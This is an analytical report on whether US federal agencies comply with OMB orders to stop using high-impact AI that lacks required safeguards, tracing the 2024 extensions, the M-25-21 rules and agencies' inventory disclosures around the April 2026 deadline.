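# Are US government orders to halt noncompliant AI systems enforced?

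## What the rules require and who applies them

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from summarizing reports to detecting benefit fraud. Since 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the AI rules for federal agencies and collects their reports, has required agencies to stop using the riskier kinds of AI if certain safeguards are missing. The first deadline was 1 December 2024, and the second, under rewritten rules, was 3 April 2026.

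It is hard to tell whether agencies obey the rules, mostly because each agency applies them to its own systems. The agency judges whether the rules cover a system, whether its safeguards are adequate and whether to excuse missing ones, and so whether the system has to stop. Several of those judgments let a system run lawfully without the full set of safeguards, so its continued use after the deadline is weak evidence of defiance. Agencies also drop software for many reasons, so dropping a system is weak evidence of enforcement.

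### How the halt requirement developed

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) set nine principles for federal AI outside defense and national security. Under one of them, agencies should keep mechanisms "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use or with the order. Each agency also had to list its AI uses, check the ones in operation, and within 120 days write a plan either to fix each inconsistent application or to "retire" it. After an official designated by the agency approved the plan, the agency had to "strive to implement" it within 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". The order therefore set no firm date for shutting off any system, and it let agencies delay if they lacked money or staff.

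Two years later Congress put the list into statute with the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which directs OMB to require each agency head to keep and publish an inventory of AI use cases for five years. A use case is one particular use of AI by an agency. The inventories list these use cases, and the later rules apply to them. The act does not require agencies to stop using any AI. Congress left that to the White House, where a new administration can rewrite the terms.

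In OMB memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, then director Young (2024) gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of minimum practices to AI that affects rights or safety, "or else stop using any AI in their operations" that did not comply.

M-24-10 lasted about a year. President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order behind it on 20 January 2025 and three days later called for the memorandum to be revised, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. The new memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (Vought, 2025), kept the halt clause in a section on "Termination of Non-Compliant AI". It gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices for what OMB now called high-impact AI. If a use case does not comply, the agency "must safely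 discontinue use of the AI functionality". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives the deadline as 3 April 2026.

Vought's memorandum is not quite consistent about what agencies must do when their high-impact AI performs poorly. The opening pages say they must "have a plan to discontinue its use", which is a much weaker duty than discontinuing it. The appendix requires them to discontinue it, without qualification. The stricter reading seems right because the appendix contains the detailed instructions.

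Because the rules refer to "functionality", they apply only to the part of a system that relies on AI. An agency can comply by switching off a risk score while the claims software around it keeps running.

### The path from use case to shutdown

Applying M-25-21 means answering a series of questions. The agency answers all of them, often through its Chief AI Officer, who promotes AI, oversees compliance with the rules and may grant exceptions.

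| Question | Who answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is it covered AI? | The agency | If not, the memorandum does not apply |
| Is it high-impact? | An agency official, who must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing when excusing a use on OMB's presumed list | If not, the minimum practices do not apply |
| Is it a pilot? | The Chief AI Officer, by certification | If so, the practices apply only "where practicable" |
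| Has the agency documented all seven practices? | The agency, where one official signs to accept the risk | If so, use may continue |
| Does a waiver cover each missing practice? | The Chief AI Officer | If so, use may continue |
| Does none of these clear it? | The agency | It must safely discontinue the AI functionality |

OMB defines covered AI broadly, using the definition in the 2019 defense authorization act, and Vought added that no system is too simple to qualify. Covered AI includes all kinds of machine learning, including generative AI, but not software that only follows human-defined rules. The rules apply to both new and existing systems, including those that a contractor develops or runs on an agency's behalf.

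M-25-21 excludes some of the most consequential AI systems. It does not apply to AI in national security systems, which are broadly those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or those that handle classified information. Other policies govern these systems, and President Trump issued a memorandum for national security agencies in June 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices to any of their AI, though Vought encouraged them to. The rules also exclude basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop AI for the agency's own use.

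The Defense Department must apply the minimum practices to its AI outside national security systems and report its waivers, but it does not have to list its individual use cases. Under M-24-10, it had to give the public yearly totals, using a form in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). The 2025 guidance has no equivalent, so inventories will show almost nothing about the department's compliance.

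#### High-impact AI and determinations

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
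- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified or sensitive information

OMB did not define "principal basis". A score that triggers a denial on its own clearly qualifies, but one that a caseworker reads alongside a thick file may not. Vought noted that, for this reason, AI can be used in a sensitive process without being high-impact. But the phrase is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an output can qualify even if the official also relied on something else. Human oversight also does not by itself stop a use from being high-impact.

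To limit disputes, Vought listed 15 kinds of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry, pre-employment screening and detection of benefits fraud. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must send the Chief AI Officer written documentation of that finding, called a determination. The Chief AI Officer can overturn the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request.

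The list's introduction limits the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency decision. Read literally, this means an official must find that the output is a principal basis before the presumption applies, by which point the presumption adds little. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Vought described these categories as "automatically presumed to be high-impact" and required paperwork from anyone who disagrees, which makes sense only if the presumption comes first. The second reading better fits the purpose of a list, but an agency that prefers the first can cite the introduction. The government's personnel office has already used the "principal basis" test to narrow the category, advising in August 2026 that some AI for evaluating job applicants probably falls outside it, as Alder reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

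#### Pilots

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer has certified it and tracks the certification centrally. Where possible, people who interact with the system must be able to opt in and out. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. Vought set no limit on a pilot's length or the number of people it affects. Pilots are also harder to scrutinize than finished systems, because the safeguard questions on OMB's inventory form apply only to fully deployed high-impact uses.

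#### The seven minimum practices

For everything else in the high-impact category, the agency must do the following and be able to document it:

1. Test the AI before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks, with expected real-world outcomes in view. If the agency cannot get at the code or data, it must test another way, for example by querying the service and studying the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
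3. Monitor performance and harmful effects once the AI is in use, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train and assess the people who operate the AI, on that particular system, so that they can interpret its output.
5. Provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use, and a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people whom an AI-enabled decision affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process will do.
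7. Offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate, and use what they send in.

Because of the qualifiers, an agency that judges an appeal inappropriate for some use could reasonably claim to have met the sixth practice without offering one. The independent reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, but that official may accept it over the reviewer's objections.

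#### Waivers, and what happens without one

A waiver excuses one use case from one or more practices. The Chief AI Officer may grant one only after a written assessment, specific to the system and its context, finds that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground fits, for example, a safety device that has to act faster than a human can approve. The second is much broader, because the agency decides which of its operations are critical and how much impediment is acceptable.

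Waivers require more paperwork than determinations. The Chief AI Officer must personally decide on each waiver, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary with the reasons. OMB does not approve the waiver. At least one department has a broader waiver power. The Homeland Security directive of October 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions, as Wilkinson reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). That power applies to the department's own directive and should not change OMB's grounds for waiving the minimum practices.

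If a high-impact use case has a compliance gap that no waiver covers, the agency must safely discontinue the AI. Vought set no deadline for this, which is sensible for a system that controls machinery but perhaps less so for one that ranks paperwork. Agencies don't file a separate notice when they switch a system off. They list the use case as "retired" in the next annual inventory, which OMB defines as having discontinued its development or operation since the previous year. The inventory form has no field for the reason.

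### What changed from M-24-10

Most of M-24-10's structure survived into 2025, with lighter demands in several places and one exit closed.

Young had used two categories, safety-impacting AI and rights-impacting AI. Nine practices applied to both, and another six applied only to rights-impacting AI. Vought merged the categories and required seven practices in all. Some of these include older practices, such as independent evaluation, which is now part of the impact assessment. But agencies no longer have to notify people when AI results in an adverse decision about them, let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable, or test whether the AI performs worse for some demographic groups. An outside expert interviewed for *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expected the single category to be much easier for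 agencies to apply because they have only one determination to make.

Before M-25-21, Young had already told agencies to consider whether an output was a "principal basis" for a decision. M-25-21 changed the procedure for determining that a presumed use does not qualify. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make that determination, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the Chief AI Officer.

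OMB's instructions are inconsistent about how agencies should report determinations to it. The body of M-25-21 has agencies send them to OMB on request, but a summary table at the end has agencies report them directly. The 2025 reporting guidance provides a form and a publication date for waivers but does not cover determinations. Although the memorandum still requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination, reclassifying a system has become considerably easier to do quietly than waiving a safeguard.

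The general exemption for pilots is also new. M-24-10 exempted little beyond AI that an agency was only evaluating for purchase or testing under controlled conditions to reach compliance.

M-25-21 does not offer the compliance extensions that were available under M-24-10. Under the earlier memo, an agency could ask OMB for up to one extra year for a use case that could not feasibly comply by December 2024. The agency had to apply by 15 October 2024, explain why the use case could not comply in time, describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime and submit a plan to comply. OMB would not renew extensions, which totaled 206. Removing them formally tightened the rules, but they were the only exception that required approval from outside the agency. Agencies decide on the remaining exceptions themselves.

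### An invented example

Suppose an agency pays rent subsidies and uses a machine-learning model to score every claim from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. The payment system freezes any claim that scores above 90 until an investigator reviews it.

The model is covered AI because it learns from data, the agency uses it in daily operations and it has nothing to do with national security. Its use is also high-impact. Benefits fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and the score alone freezes the payment. That makes the score a principal basis for an action that affects someone's housing, even though an investigator follows up later.

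Suppose the agency changes the workflow so that nothing freezes automatically and investigators see the score alongside a dozen other indicators. An official could then determine in writing that the score is no longer a principal basis, and if the Chief AI Officer doesn't overrule it, the process ends and the model keeps running. But if investigators open only the files with high scores, they are still using the score to choose whom to investigate, and the determination is wrong.

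If the agency keeps the automatic freeze, it might try to classify the system as a pilot. A six-month trial in two field offices, certified by the Chief AI Officer, would probably qualify, but a nationwide system that has run for three years should not.

In this example, the agency follows all but two of the required practices. It has tested the model, monitors it, has trained its investigators, keeps a human in charge of the final decision and lets claimants appeal. But it has taken no public feedback, because it fears teaching fraudsters how the model works, and nobody independent has reviewed the impact assessment. The agency can argue that feedback is not "appropriate" here, or its Chief AI Officer can waive that requirement. It has no such excuse for the missing review. A colleague from another office could do the review without raising anyone's risk, and it is hard to see how this would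 impede critical operations. Under M-24-10 the agency could have asked OMB for more time, but under M-25-21 it had to finish the review by 3 April 2026 or switch off the score and send claims to investigators some other way, though the payment system could stay on.

### Who does what

The agency head appoints the Chief AI Officer and, in the large departments, sets up an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary. Vought also told agency heads to let officials accept the risk of an AI use "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably those responsible for the program's results. So the office that wanted a high-impact system will often be the one that approves its continued use.

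The Chief AI Officer keeps the inventory, sets up the process for deciding what is high-impact, certifies pilots, grants and revokes waivers, and oversees compliance. The same official must promote AI adoption across the agency. M-24-10 also required this officer to establish controls to ensure that the agency did not use noncompliant AI. In addition, the officer had to help other officials weigh AI risks when they granted an authorization to operate, which would have tied the AI rules to the security approval that federal information systems already need before they go into use. M-25-21 has no matching instruction. Vought kept the authorization requirement but described accepting AI risk as a separate process.

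OMB writes the rules and the reporting forms, collects the inventories and waiver reports, and chairs the council of Chief AI Officers. It can ask any agency for its determinations and for proof that it follows the minimum practices, either separately or as part of what Vought called "periodic accountability reviews". M-25-21 does not require an agency to get OMB's approval before it continues using a system, and it sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Vought wrote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so the tenant with the frozen subsidy could appeal the freeze or sue under some other law, but could not sue to enforce the halt clause.

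## The December 2024 deadline and its 206 extensions

M-24-10's halt clause took effect on 1 December 2024. By 16 December agencies had reported 227 AI uses that affected people's rights or safety, and OMB had granted 206 extensions of up to a year, according to the *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a summary on the federal chief information officers' website. The number of extensions is equal to about 91% of the number of reported uses, which suggests that nearly every system facing the deadline got more time, though the true share is less certain.

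### What the 91% measures

The count of 227 was early and incomplete. On 17 December, OMB's consolidated dataset, the *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), covered 1,757 use cases at 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, OMB had added the departments of Education, Justice and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration, and the total had risen to 2,133. Of these use cases, 351 affected rights or safety, 124 more than in the earlier count, and Justice accounted for all 124. If OMB granted no extensions after December, the 206 would be 59% of the 351.

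At least eight of the 206 extensions went to uses outside the 227 counted in December. OMB's dataset listed 34 rights- or safety-impacting uses at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which received only five extensions. At least 29 of the 227 uses therefore had no extension, and at most 198 could have had one. Some of the extensions outside the December count probably went to the Justice Department. Extension requests were due two months before the inventories, so a department could have received extensions before OMB published its list. Agencies could also report some uses to OMB and withhold them from the public.

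Some of the 227 uses needed no extension because agencies had not started them. Excluding these would raise the share that got extensions.

### Why OMB gave more time

OMB weighed three things: the agency's reasons for missing the deadline, its plans to comply and limit the risks in the meantime, and "potential service interruptions to critical government processes" if the AI had to go offline. The first two match what OMB had told agencies to put in their requests, but the third was not on that list. It gave agencies a better case for keeping noncompliant systems they depended on than ones they barely used. That makes sense for software that reads hospital scans, but it weakened the deadline considerably.

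Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. Yet in *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), reported that by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Those percentages mean that at most 113 of the 227 uses could have lacked one or both, far fewer than the 206 extensions.

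Both sets of figures can be right. A use needed an extension if it lacked even one required practice, and rights-impacting AI had to meet as many as 15. If each practice were in place for 95% of uses and the gaps fell at random, only 46% of uses would have all 15. Real gaps tend to cluster in the same uses, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. But at least one gap was wide, since by Martorana's account slightly under half of rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing the AI's result or opting out of it.

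The extensions and Martorana's percentages also reflect different dates. An agency could request an extension in October to finish an impact assessment and finish it in November, and the extension would still count among the 206. Martorana's percentages describe the December inventory, which did not include the Justice Department, while the extensions probably did.

The percentages also rely on agencies' own reports. OMB's form used a multiple-choice question to ask whether an agency had conducted an assessment, so the answers don't show how good the assessment was. Martorana wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", although it granted 206.

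### Which systems got time

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had by far the most uses at stake.

| Agency | Rights- or safety-impacting uses, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 |
| Justice | 124 |
| Homeland Security | 34 |
| Agency for International Development | 17 |
| Social Security Administration | 9 |
| Eleven other agencies | 22 |

Homeland Security had five of the 206 extensions, and the other agencies had 201. Even if the smaller agencies had one for each of their 48 listed uses, VA and Justice would have at least 153 between them, unless some extensions covered uses withheld from the public list.

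Most of VA's 145 uses were medical, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). A department spokesperson told the outlet that many of VA's AI uses were devices that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared. That clearance did not satisfy M-24-10, which required agencies to test AI in the setting where they used it and to tell patients about it. But it does make switching off a device over a missing document seem unwise. GAO (2025) told Congress that VA had also reported difficulty complying with federal AI policy and finding enough technical resources and money.

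The Justice Department disclosed less. In its *AI Inventory*, updated on 21 January 2025, seven weeks after the deadline, it promised to publish its risk mitigation strategies later.

Homeland Security named every system that got an extension. Its Chief AI Officer at the time, Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, reported 29 rights- or safety-impacting uses in operation. Of these, 24 met the minimum practices, none had a waiver, and the other five had until 1 December 2025:

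- CBP Translate, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers use for informal conversations
- Babel, which searches social media and other public sources for information on people whom officers have already singled out
- Fivecast ONYX, which does much the same
- Passive Body Scanner, which looks for concealed objects on pedestrians at border facilities
- Video Analysis Tool, which picks out faces in video evidence so that investigators can compare them with databases

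The department was waiting for information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. This is a reasonable reason for delay, but it also means the department was using these tools without knowing some basic facts about them. Hysen expected all five to comply well before the extensions ran out.

Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticized how little the inventory revealed about these extensions. The inventory gave an end date for each system but didn't explain why the system had missed the deadline or why it should stay on in the meantime. Hysen's post explained the missed deadlines but didn't justify keeping the systems on, which would be hard to do for some of the five. The department was already planning to drop ONYX in 2025 to save money, so it could presumably have managed without the system a few months earlier.

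*The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), on the department's website, described the department as "in full compliance", although five of its systems had not met the minimum practices. This was legally fair because an extension satisfied the memorandum, so a department could claim compliance without having all its safeguards in place.

### Whether anything stopped

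Of the 29 uses in operation at Homeland Security, 24 were compliant and five had extensions, so the deadline stopped none of them. The department retired one rights- or safety-impacting use shortly after 1 December but had never deployed it. OMB's summary mentions no shutdowns at other agencies.

That doesn't prove there were none. An agency with a weak tool might have dropped it in the autumn rather than write a detailed extension request, and the inventory would show the retirement date but not the reason.

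CBP One, a prominent app for people seeking asylum at the border, shut down soon after the deadline, on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. It was not one of the five systems with extensions, so Homeland Security had counted it as compliant. The timing suggests that a change in immigration policy, rather than the AI rules, led to the shutdown.

The clearest sign that the deadline mattered comes from Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to estimate how likely a noncitizen is to stop complying with monitoring after release from detention. Hysen wrote that the department had to bring the system into compliance by 1 December or shut it down. A review found that ICE had not tested the scores enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared the scores with what people did, found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of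 origin, and kept the system running.

Without the deadline, ICE might have run that test later or not at all. Still, the department that wanted to keep the system also designed the test and judged the result. Just Security pointed out that Hysen's explanation covered bias but not the other risks in the inventory, such as high scores for people who are unlikely to abscond.

### From the first deadline to the second

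| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10 |
| 15 October 2024 | Extension requests are due |
| 1 December 2024 | First deadline to comply or stop |
| 3 April 2025 | M-25-21 replaces M-24-10 |
| 1 December 2025 | Latest date to which an extension could run |
| 3 April 2026 | Second deadline to comply or stop |

M-24-10's halt clause was in force for only four months. In March 2025 a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union urged the new administration to keep the minimum practices and the inventories, arguing that federal law required both (ACLU, 2025). Vought's memorandum kept both, though with fewer practices, but it gave agencies a new 365-day window during which they could keep running high-impact systems (Biometric Update, *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*).

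When the rules changed, the longest extensions had eight months left. Systems with these extensions gained another four months, so the rules allowed them to run without the full set of safeguards for 16 months after the original deadline.

There appears to be no public count of how many of the 206 uses reached full compliance, and later inventories give only indirect evidence. MeriTalk reported that VA listed 72 of its 367 uses as retired in 2025, but that category includes projects that VA abandoned before using them. Homeland Security's 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory* lists a high-impact CBP tool for analyzing social media as deployed. It does the same kind of work as Babel and may be the same product.

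### Phasing-in or retreat

The extensions could have been a sensible way to phase in a demanding rule. Agencies had eight months to find their AI, classify it and apply the practices, and many were clearly not ready. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) found plans from only 31 of 50 agencies two months after they were due. Several plans did little more than restate the memorandum, and the Energy Department's did not explain what the department would do with a noncompliant use. Switching off well over a hundred systems in December, many of them probably medical, could have done more harm than leaving them on for a year. M-24-10 had provided for limited extensions from the start.

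The less charitable reading is that OMB relaxed the deadline as soon as it would have forced agencies to shut systems down. OMB granted so many extensions that they were the normal outcome outside Homeland Security. It also counted the disruption of a shutdown as a reason to avoid one, though stopping almost any useful system would cause some disruption. OMB's summary doesn't give the number of requests it refused, so readers can't tell how closely it reviewed them. Before the extensions ran out, a new memorandum gave all agencies another year.

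The December 2024 extensions seem better explained as a way of phasing in the rule. Homeland Security brought most of its systems into compliance and asked for more time on only five, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the deadline wouldn't be enforced. The rule's replacement in April 2025 is harder to explain as phasing in. It was part of a new administration's reversal of the previous one's AI policy, and there is no sign that Vought meant it to spare the systems with extensions, but it did. OMB would have had to enforce its ban on renewing extensions on 1 December 2025, but that date passed without consequence because the rule had been replaced.

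If the extra time had worked as intended, the systems that received it should have been nearly ready by early 2026, but the Justice Department's probably were not. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the department's components were still working on the required practices for their high-impact uses. This is weaker evidence against phasing in the requirements than it looks, because after April 2025 no agency had to finish by the date in its extension.

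## What agencies reported around the April 2026 deadline

By the second deadline, on 3 April 2026, agencies were reporting far more AI use than at the first. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, last updated on 14 April, listed 3,611 use cases, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies labeled 445 of them high-impact, and VA again had the most of these, with 215, including a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers.

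Not all 445 had to meet the minimum practices by April. Agencies also list AI that is not in full operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website's breakdown of OMB's data, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 pilots and 314 retired uses, with no stage given for the rest. It doesn't break down the high-impact uses by stage, but VA had only about 90 of its 215 in full operation.

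### How fast the inventory grew

GovExec reported that disclosed government AI uses had grown 105% since 2024, measured from OMB's December 2024 count of 1,757. The federal technology news site FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, reported growth of nearly 70%, measured from OMB's later count of 2,133, which included the Justice Department and three other agencies. The lower figure is fairer because the 2025 total also includes those agencies.

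Even 70% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because of a change in reporting. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development projects, and that the increase did not reflect a major change in its use of AI. Without NASA, the government's total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. The Energy Department's list also more than quadrupled, to 340. It had grown sharply once before, in 2023, and then shrunk the next year. The department attributed the 2023 increase to clearer instructions on what counted as research.

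NASA's research projects also lower the share of uses that agencies consider risky. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that high-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory, compared with 16.5% for rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024. Leaving NASA out raises the 2025 share to about 14%, so NASA accounts for more than a third of the fall. The change in definition probably explains some of the rest.

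### What agencies had to disclose

OMB's reporting guidance requires agencies to answer nine questions about safeguards for each fully deployed high-impact use. Three concern the impact assessment: whether the agency has completed it, what effects the AI could have, and whether anyone independent has reviewed the use. The other six cover testing, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and feedback. Together, the nine questions touch on all seven minimum practices.

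Seven of the questions are multiple-choice, one is a checklist and one takes a written answer. None covers test results, the date the agency finished a practice or the name of the official who accepted the risk.

OMB also set no date for agencies to report compliance in their inventories. It originally wanted the inventories published by 2 December 2025 but moved the date to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown. The new date was still two months before the compliance deadline, so the first public versions could not show which agencies had met it. OMB therefore told agencies to update their inventories "as appropriate" to reflect compliance, but it left the update out of its table of required actions.

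An agency that posted nothing in April might therefore have complied. But M-25-21 required agencies to document the practices by 3 April, so an agency that met that deadline would already have had the answers to OMB's questions.

### What the consolidated data show

AI Analytics counted the answers in OMB's machine-readable file, most recently on 20 August 2026. Agencies used their own wording, such as "CAIO Review", so the site sorted the answers into a few comparable categories. It recorded an empty field as "not stated" rather than as a no.

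| Safeguard | Complete | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

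These counts cover all 445 high-impact uses, whatever their stage. Many of the blanks are legitimate because agencies did not have to answer for pilots, retired uses or projects in development. The "complete" column is more informative about deployed uses because it gives upper limits. At most 45 deployed uses could have had testing marked complete, and at most 16 could have had an established appeals process. Agencies reported only 37 finished impact assessments, so at most 37 deployed uses could have had everything marked either complete or inapplicable.

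Much of the file behind those poor numbers seems to predate the deadline. VA said in April that it had complied, and it filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. If OMB had included those answers, its file would show at least 90 uses with testing complete, but it shows only half that many, so VA's April answers are almost certainly missing. If all 215 of VA's entries are blank in OMB's file, they make up about two-thirds of the blanks, and the other agencies left about 103 of their 230 high-impact uses blank.

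The same problem affects a figure Brookings reported on 15 April, that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The figure fairly described OMB's data but was too high for what agencies had disclosed by then. Even if all 230 high-impact uses outside VA were deployed and had gaps, adding VA's 90 completed entries would bring the share down to 72%. The true share was probably lower, because many of the 230 were not deployed.

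### What agencies said, and what their inventories showed

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares the agencies' answers with their updated inventories. The table covers the seven agencies with the most informative results, and its second column gives AI Analytics' counts from OMB's file.

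| Agency | High-impact uses | What the agency said | What its updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | It had complied | All nine fields filled in for 90 deployed uses |
| Energy | 29 | No comment | No high-impact label on the two deployed uses that had carried one |
| State | 3 | It had decommissioned nothing | Two uses with some practices in place and no information on appeals |
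| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 2 | It was still checking its uses | One deployed use that did not meet all the requirements |
| NASA | 1 | It had complied and removed uses that fell short | Monitoring in progress, independent review not completed |
| Labor | None listed | It had complied and paused or discontinued uses that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
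| General Services Administration | None listed | It had not had to terminate anything | No risk levels |

VA's answer matters most because it covers so many systems. Its earlier public inventory had no sections for the safeguards and disclosed almost nothing about them, while the new one reports on them for all 90 deployed uses. VA may have finished most of the work long before. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on largely the same practices since March 2024. Or VA may have rushed through the forms in March 2026. The inventory has no completion dates, so outsiders can't tell. VA also moved four high-impact uses out of deployed status, which exempted them.

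The Labor Department came closest to saying that it had enforced the halt clause. A spokesperson told FedScoop that it had "no active non‑compliant high‑risk AI use cases" and had paused or discontinued any that fell short. But the department named none of them, and its earlier inventory had not given risk levels, so there is no list of high-risk systems to check the claim against. It is unclear whether the department stopped something important or only a few minor projects.

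NASA's statement that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails is harder to accept, because its own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished and the independent review as not completed. M-25-21 requires both. If the system was fully deployed and had no waiver, NASA should have stopped using it. It is also unclear whether NASA ended the uses it "removed" or only took them off the list.

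EPA more clearly missed the deadline. In its entry, the agency reported a deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements and described its checks as still underway. It didn't say that it had suspended the system. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* web page was revised again on 4 May, so the agency may have met the remaining requirements about a month late.

The State Department may have left out information on appeals because the memorandum requires appeals only where appropriate. But it could have marked the field "not applicable", as other agencies did.

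The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration, all smaller agencies, had nothing to report because they had identified no high-impact uses. That doesn't necessarily mean they had none. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

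FedScoop did not report results for every agency with high-impact uses. The Social Security Administration had nine such uses, the National Credit Union Administration had five, and Agriculture and Treasury had four each.

### The five departments with no April update

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services (HHS), Transportation and Commerce had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Together they had at least 171 of the 445 high-impact uses, including 169 at Justice and Homeland Security.

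#### Homeland Security

Homeland Security had some excuse for being late because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a legal obligation, because "people knew this deadline was coming up". The shutdown might explain a late inventory, but it is a poor reason to keep running systems without safeguards.

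The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses, but had erased some answers and changed the labels or status of several systems. *DHS AI Updated Use Case Inventory Library* (2026), a podcast episode about the update, counted 47 active high-impact uses, 35 of them fully deployed.

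The update leaves more than three months unexplained. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July with the uses that previously had no information about safeguards. The department ran those systems in breach of the rules for weeks if it finished the work in June, but it broke no clear rule if it finished by 3 April and only published late. The inventory doesn't show which happened, again because it has no completion dates.

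Even a completed entry can be disputed. The Transportation Security Administration began using a high-impact screening tool called Answer Engine on 11 June and reported that an appeals process was "not applicable". Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or denied travel. If he is right, the agency should offer an appeal.

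#### Justice

The Justice Department had 114 high-impact AI uses, about a quarter of the government's total. It is unclear whether the department has published an update since FedScoop's survey in April 2026. Its earlier inventory gave little reason to think it would be ready by the deadline. MeriTalk reported that none of the nine high-impact uses at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had a completed impact assessment, and the bureau was still working on fail-safes and monitoring.

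The Justice Department may have finished all this in the weeks before the deadline, or it may have kept using the systems without finishing. Because the department had that many high-impact uses, its missing April update left the largest gap in the public evidence about the deadline.

#### Health and Human Services

HHS promised in its compliance plan that all its divisions would apply the practices to high-impact AI by 3 April 2026, according to a summary on the legal publishing site JD Supra. In June 2026, HHS's inventory page still listed the 2025 inventory with no sign of a revision.

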